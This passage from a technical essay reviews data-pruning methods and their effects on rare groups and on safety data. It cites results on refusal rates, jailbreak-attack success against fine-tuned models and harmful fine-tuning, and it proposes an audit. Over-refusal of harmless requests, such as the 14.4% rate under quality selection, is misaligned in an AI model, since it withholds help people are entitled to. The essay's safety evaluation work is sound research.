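This substitution is approximate. In the two-class example, the ratio of the error rates is 2.5 instead of 2, and using that ratio gives errors of 11.1% for the easy class and 8.2% for the hard one. The worse error is still lower than the original 12.1%, but the easy class now has it instead of the hard one.

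The invented figures below show what the rule does to a rare class in a set of driving images.

| Class | Images | Error rate | Random, keep 10% | DRoP, keep 10% | DRoP, keep 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 10,000 | 5% | 1,000 | 730 | 4,450 |
| Cyclists | 1,000 | 20% | 100 | 292 | 1,000 |
| Wheelchair users | 100 | 60% | 10 | 88 | 100 |

Wheelchair users get a large quota here because the model often gets them wrong. A rare class with a low error rate would get a small quota, however harmful a mistake on it might be. Wrong labels also raise a class's error rate and so its quota. The error rates of rare classes are uncertain too. If the developer has only 10 held-out images of wheelchair users and the model gets six wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from 26% to 88%.

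In the benchmarks, DRoP substantially improved accuracy on the weakest classes. Pruning CIFAR-100 to half its size with DRoP raised worst-class accuracy from the full dataset's 35.8% to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by just under 6 percentage points. Random pruning to the same size lowers average accuracy only slightly less, so most of that loss comes from having less data. Vysogorets and colleagues also trained on the full dataset, using the same error rates to give mistakes on weak classes more weight, but this raised worst-class accuracy by only 5.7 points.

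DRoP also works when some classes start out rarer than others. On versions of TinyImageNet in which the largest class was 2, 5 or 20 times the size of the smallest, DRoP beat EL2N on both average and worst-class accuracy. On Waterbirds, it did about as well for the worst group as specialized methods that train on all the images. But average accuracy fell sharply when 40% or less of the images were kept, because the quotas cut so heavily into the common groups.

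### Pruning with reversed gender words

Group labels are sometimes unnecessary because particular words identify the group. Zayed, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet*, use such words to make detectors of sexist and toxic comments treat the sexes alike. They copy each training sentence with the gender reversed, so that "he" becomes "she", "king" becomes "queen" and John becomes Alice. Then they score the sentence s by how much the model's output f changes for the reversed copy s′:

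GE(s) = ‖f(s) − f(s′)‖

The score is modeled on EL2N, but it compares two predictions rather than a prediction and the label. A sentence without gender words scores 0. The researchers keep a random 30 to 50% of the original sentences and up to 50% of the reversed copies, choosing those with the highest scores.

This gave more equal predictions for the two genders than training on all the originals and copies, across three datasets and two language models. Keeping the lowest-scoring copies gave the least equal predictions. Zayed and colleagues report losing at most 3% in AUC, a measure of how reliably a classifier ranks harmful text above harmless text. That limit partly reflects their selection method, since they chose the fairest mixture from those that stayed within it.

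The fairness measures compare the model's predictions before and after the gender words change, so a detector that never flagged anything would get a perfect score. A separate check is needed to confirm that the detector still catches abuse of each group. The method also treats gender as binary, a simplification the researchers acknowledge.

### Matching the original mix

For an assistant, the relevant attributes may be whether an answer refuses, how long it is, or whether it agrees with the user. Zeng and colleagues, whose study found that ordinary selection methods shift an assistant's refusals, propose a remedy called alignment-aware selection. It chooses the kept set S from the original data P to maximize

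Σ_{x in S} u(x) + λ c(S) − ρ ‖a(S) − a(P)‖²

where u(x) is the usual score, c(S) rewards coverage, and a(·) is the average of the attributes in a set. The constants λ and ρ set the importance of coverage and of matching. Classifiers, language-model judges or simple rules can supply the attributes.

The method builds the kept set one example at a time. Suppose refusals make up 10% of the original data but 15% of the examples kept so far. The method then subtracts 2ρ × 0.05 from the next refusal's score, making that refusal less likely to be chosen. If refusals are underrepresented, it raises the score instead.

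The table compares the results with those of random and quality-based selection at a budget of 10% of the tokens.

| Measure | Random | Quality | Alignment-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 67.9 | 71.6 | 71.4 |
| Refusal of harmful requests (%) | 81.2 | 85.1 | 81.9 |
| Refusal of harmless requests (%) | 9.6 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Average answer length (tokens) | 184 | 207 | 190 |

Matching kept nearly all of the gain in task score and removed most of the change in behavior, including the increase in refusals of harmful requests. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests was 71.4 percentage points, about the same as for random selection. So matching prevents an unplanned shift in caution, but it doesn't make the assistant better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

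The developer also has to choose the right attributes to match. When Zeng and colleagues matched only topics, their measure of drift in answer length fell from 12.3 to 10.8. Matching style reduced it to 4.4, and matching everything reduced it to 3.1.

A pruned dataset that matches the original data has the same shortages. If 100 of 100,000 examples concern carbon monoxide, a perfectly matched 10% selection contains 10 of them, the number random pruning would keep on average.

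The squared penalty barely enforces even that. Losing all 100 carbon monoxide examples changes their share by 0.001, which adds 0.000001 to the squared gap. Letting refusals rise from 10% to 15% adds 0.0025, 2,500 times as much. A developer could correct this by dividing each gap by the attribute's original share or by replacing a(P) with a target that gives carbon monoxide a larger share. Both changes require a tag for carbon monoxide.

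### An equal share for each kind of harm

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues set such a target for safety examples in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025). They trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, plus a few examples from Bianchi and colleagues' safety dataset of 2,483. They first used a classifier to sort the safety dataset into four types, based on whether the instruction was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. When they added 50 examples of one type at a time, refusals of harmful instructions worked best. They then had a language model assign categories of harm, and drew the same number of refusals from each.

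The table gives the average harmfulness of the trained models' answers on a scale from 0 to 4. Without any safety examples, the average was 2.37.

| Safety examples added | Random | Equal categories | Equal categories, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Which examples were chosen mattered most when there were about 100 to 250 of them. With 150 examples, attacks on the model succeeded 20.4% of the time with the balanced refusals and 27.4% with random examples. With 1,000, the difference was less than one percentage point. The balanced refusals also did better on average than random examples with each of four other models, though for one model the difference was very small.

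The paper's headline result is a 41% reduction in harmfulness from adding 0.05% more data. The 41% figure matches a result for adding 100 examples chosen by a related method, but 100 is 0.5% of 20,000, not 0.05%.

Equal quotas per category protect a hazard only if it has its own category. The researchers took their definitions from a scheme with 14 categories, so 150 examples would allow about 11 for each. If a category contains 200 refusals and two of them concern carbon monoxide, a random draw of 11 has only about an 11% chance of including either. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed list of harms is a limitation and suggest using clustering to find finer categories.

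### Ranking against a safety reference set

A developer can collect a small reference set of safe or harmful answers instead of labeling every training example. A ranker then estimates how training on each example would change the model's behavior on that set.

*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to clean fine-tuning data that contains unsafe examples. It gives each example an adjustable weight and looks for weights that make the trained model good at predicting a set of safe answers. The full version of the algorithm trains two models, one on the weighted data alone and the other on the weighted data plus the safe answers. If the second model predicts an example worse than the first, the algorithm lowers that example's weight, because such an example conflicts with the safe answers.

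To save memory, the experiments used a shortcut that leaves out the first model and assumes its loss is zero. The algorithm then lowers an example's weight according to the second model's loss alone. An unusual but safe example can also have a high loss, so the shortcut could discard the rare cases a developer wants to keep.

The test data combined 90,000 ordinary instruction examples with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones. Smaller models, Pythia and Phi-3, ranked the examples. The table shows how much better models trained on the selected examples did on two safety tests than a model trained on all of them, in percentage points of GPT-4's preferences.

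| Share kept | SEAL, ranked by Pythia | SEAL, ranked by Phi-3 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.7 | 19.1 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 14.5 | 14.2 | 15.2 |

SEAL was much better than random pruning when it kept 80% of the data, which is almost exactly the share of ordinary examples. It was no better when it kept 20%. At that size, random pruning also removes four fifths of the unsafe examples, and the shorter training probably does less damage to the model's existing safety. SEAL was only slightly better than random pruning on fine-tuning data with no unsafe examples. In the main experiment, SEAL's safe answers came from the same source as the ordinary examples, so the ranker may have partly learned to recognize that source.

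*Pharmacist* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2025) ranks the safety examples themselves, to help an assistant stay safe even if a customer later fine-tunes it on harmful data. For each candidate set of weights, the algorithm takes one training step on the weighted safety data, simulates a step on 200 harmful examples, and then measures the loss on 200 safe validation examples. It gives more weight to safety examples that keep this loss low.

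The table shows what percentage of answers to malicious instructions a moderation model judged unsafe, averaged over customer datasets with up to 30% harmful examples. TaskVary is an earlier method that keeps the safety examples least similar to the customer's data.

| Safety data and number kept | All | Random | TaskVary | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, 5,000 of 11,604 | 62.1 | 65.1 | 76.7 | 61.6 |
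| RepNoise-Refusal, 2,500 of 5,018 | 25.9 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 25.9 |

Pharmacist did about as well as using all the safety data and three to four points better than random pruning. With another model, Qwen2.5, it did four points better than random pruning but 3.5 points worse than using all the safety data. Even in the best BeaverTails result, most answers were unsafe, and 55.7% were already unsafe when the customer's data contained no harmful examples.

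*Follow the Gradient* presents a method for finding examples that damage safety without looking harmful. The method calculates each example's gradient in a small language model, using only the last four blocks of the network to save time. It compares these gradients with those of 43,469 unsafe answers and removes the 20% of examples whose gradients are most similar. Scoring all 939,343 examples in the Tülu 3 dataset took about an hour on eight high-end processors.

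The researchers then trained three models on the remaining data and attacked them with strings of text automatically optimized to make a model comply with harmful requests.

| Model | All data, attacks that succeed | After a language-model judge removed 20% | After gradient tracing removed 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

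Gradient tracing also worked better than random removal, and scores on general tests mostly changed little. The removed examples often included Python error messages, simple coding tasks and arithmetic word problems. The researchers suggest that such direct examples might teach a model to comply immediately, but they haven't tested this explanation. They also didn't count how many refusals or hazard warnings the filter removed. A correct answer about which cleaning products to keep apart might have a gradient similar to that of an answer explaining how to make a toxic gas.

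### Hazards missing from the reference set

A small reference set will omit many rare hazards. If a hazard accounts for one in 1,000 harmful requests, a random sample of 200 such requests misses it 82% of the time. None of these three studies appears to have tested what happens to a hazard that the reference set leaves out.

Refusals have a lot in common, so a refusal about carbon monoxide may help a model predict refusals about other poisons, and rank well even if the reference set never mentions the gas. But hundreds of refusals about weapons or drugs could do the same, so the carbon monoxide example has no advantage over them. A developer who keeps only a small share of the ranked examples could lose the one about carbon monoxide.

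*Follow the Gradient* provides indirect evidence that gradients can link examples about different subjects. Earlier research had found that training a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The paper compared the gradients of insecure and secure code examples with those of the harmful answers. In 86.5% of comparisons for a Mistral model, a randomly chosen insecure example had a gradient more similar to those of the harmful answers than a randomly chosen secure one did, but this fell to 60.4% for a Qwen model. Guessing would give 50%. This suggests that a ranker can sometimes detect harmful examples outside the subjects in its reference set, though it doesn't show that the ranker would keep rare refusals.

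A developer could test this by removing one category of harm from the reference set, ranking the data again, and counting how many refusal examples in that category remain after pruning. The refusal rate of a model trained on the pruned data would then show whether losing the others matters.

### Spreading the kept set without group labels

A developer who has only difficulty scores can draw examples from across the range of scores rather than mainly from one end. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, divide the range into bands of equal width and try to draw the same number of examples from each. They start with the smallest band. If a band has fewer examples than its share, they keep all of them and divide the unused places among the remaining bands.

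Suppose a developer wants to keep 1,000 of a dataset's 10,000 examples. The method first discards a set share of the hardest examples, here 500, and then divides the remaining 9,500 into five bands.

| Difficulty band | Examples | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 6,000 | 238 | 4% |
| Fairly easy | 2,000 | 238 | 12% |
| Medium | 1,000 | 237 | 24% |
| Fairly hard | 450 | 237 | 53% |
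| Hardest remaining | 50 | 50 | 100% |

A rare case in one of the harder bands is much more likely to survive than under random pruning. But if it is among the 500 hardest examples, the initial cut removes it. That cut is meant to remove mislabeled examples, which get difficulty scores similar to those of rare cases.

With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training examples kept, the method reached an average accuracy of 85.7%, compared with 79.0% for random pruning and 34.0% for keeping the examples with the most forgetting events. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to coverage, which they measure by the average distance from a test example to the nearest kept one. But to limit the influence of outliers, they excluded test examples that a model trained on all the data had misclassified, which are the ones most likely to resemble a rare hazard.

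The evidence for minority groups is mixed. In Dharmasiri and colleagues' comparison, a version of stratified selection without the initial cut had higher worst-group accuracy than random pruning on two of the five datasets shown earlier and lower on the other three.

Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026), in *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*, consider models that go through several rounds of training. Examples that are most useful in the current round may leave the model worse at learning the next subject. Their long-horizon score for an example x is

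s(x) = u(x) + λ c(x) + η p(x) − ρ a(x)

where u is its immediate usefulness, c rewards subjects that earlier selections covered poorly, p rewards similarity to a small set of examples standing in for future tasks, and a penalizes repeated selection of the same skill or gradient direction. The other letters are weights that the developer chooses.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on general instructions, mathematics, code, reasoning and safety in turn, keeping 25% of the data each time.

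| Selection method | Score on the current task | Score on the worst task | Forgetting of earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2 | 49.8 | 4.8 |
| Highest loss | 61.9 | 43.2 | 8.6 |
| Diversity | 59.5 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Long-horizon | 61.4 | 53.1 | 3.9 |

Choosing examples by loss gave the best current score in the table but the worst result on the weakest task, which suggests a risk in pruning mathematics or code data first and leaving safety for later. The long-horizon method did best on the weakest task. But each "task" is a subject as broad as safety, so the average could hide lost coverage of one hazard. The method also needs the stand-in examples for p, which can omit a hazard just as a safety reference set can.

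### An audit a developer could run

Whichever remedy a developer chooses, the only way to know what it did to a rare group is to count. An audit has four steps:

1. Before pruning, tag the groups that matter, such as refusals by hazard. For preference data, tag each judgment by the annotator's group and by which answer it favors, before anyone combines the labels.
2. After pruning, calculate each group's retention ratio with a confidence interval.
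3. Prune the same data at random many times, and compare the results.
4. Train models on the pruned set and on random sets of the same size, then test them on each group separately.

Tagging errors can hide the loss of a rare group from an audit. Suppose 100 of 100,000 examples concern carbon monoxide, and a program tags 90 of them but wrongly tags 1% of the other examples, or 999. If pruning removes all 90 correctly tagged examples and treats the 999 wrongly tagged ones like average data, the tagged group's retention ratio is 999 / 1,089, or about 0.92. The audit would show almost no loss. Someone therefore has to read the tagged examples, at least for the rarest groups.

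The next table gives exact 95% binomial intervals for a group left with half its expected number of examples when pruning keeps 10% of the data overall.

| Group size | Examples kept | Retention ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.49 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.16 to 1.13 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.24 to 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.37 to 0.65 |

With 20 examples, the data is consistent with both a method that removes nearly the whole group and one that more than doubles its share. Even if none of the 20 survive, the interval runs from 0 to 1.68, because random pruning would also remove all of them 12% of the time. A milder cut is easier to judge. If the developer keeps half the data and 5 of the 20 survive, the ratio is again 0.5, but the interval is 0.17 to 0.98. Similar examples tend to survive or disappear together, so these intervals usually understate the true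 uncertainty.

The interval describes how the method would treat similar examples. The developer knows what happened to these 20 and can restore the missing 19 without a statistical test.

Comparisons between trained models need controls too. Zeng and colleagues give every method the same number of tokens, so that methods that prefer long answers don't get extra training. They also compare each selection with a random one that has the same mix of topics, which separates the effect of topic from that of style or safety.

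Their statistical test is weaker than its 95% interval suggests. They run each method with three random seeds, pair each run with a random-selection run, and resample the three differences to get the interval. With only three differences, the interval runs from the smallest to the largest, so it excludes zero whenever all three have the same sign. This happens by chance a quarter of the time. At least six pairs would have to agree to bring that chance below the usual 5%.

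When a developer tests many groups, the worst score can be low by chance alone. Suppose an assistant correctly handles 90% of requests about each of 50 hazards, and the developer tests it with 20 requests per hazard. The worst hazard will probably score 75% or lower. The developer should therefore compare this score with the worst score of a model trained on a random selection, and retest any hazard with a suspiciously low score using new requests. Detecting a real fall from 90% to 70% takes about 60 requests for each model. Developers can usually write more test requests even when they can't find more training examples.

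For preference data, the equivalent test measures how well a reward model predicts held-out judgments from each group of annotators. The developer has to keep the individual judgments in the test set too, because majority labels would hide a loss of accuracy for groups that disagree with the majority.
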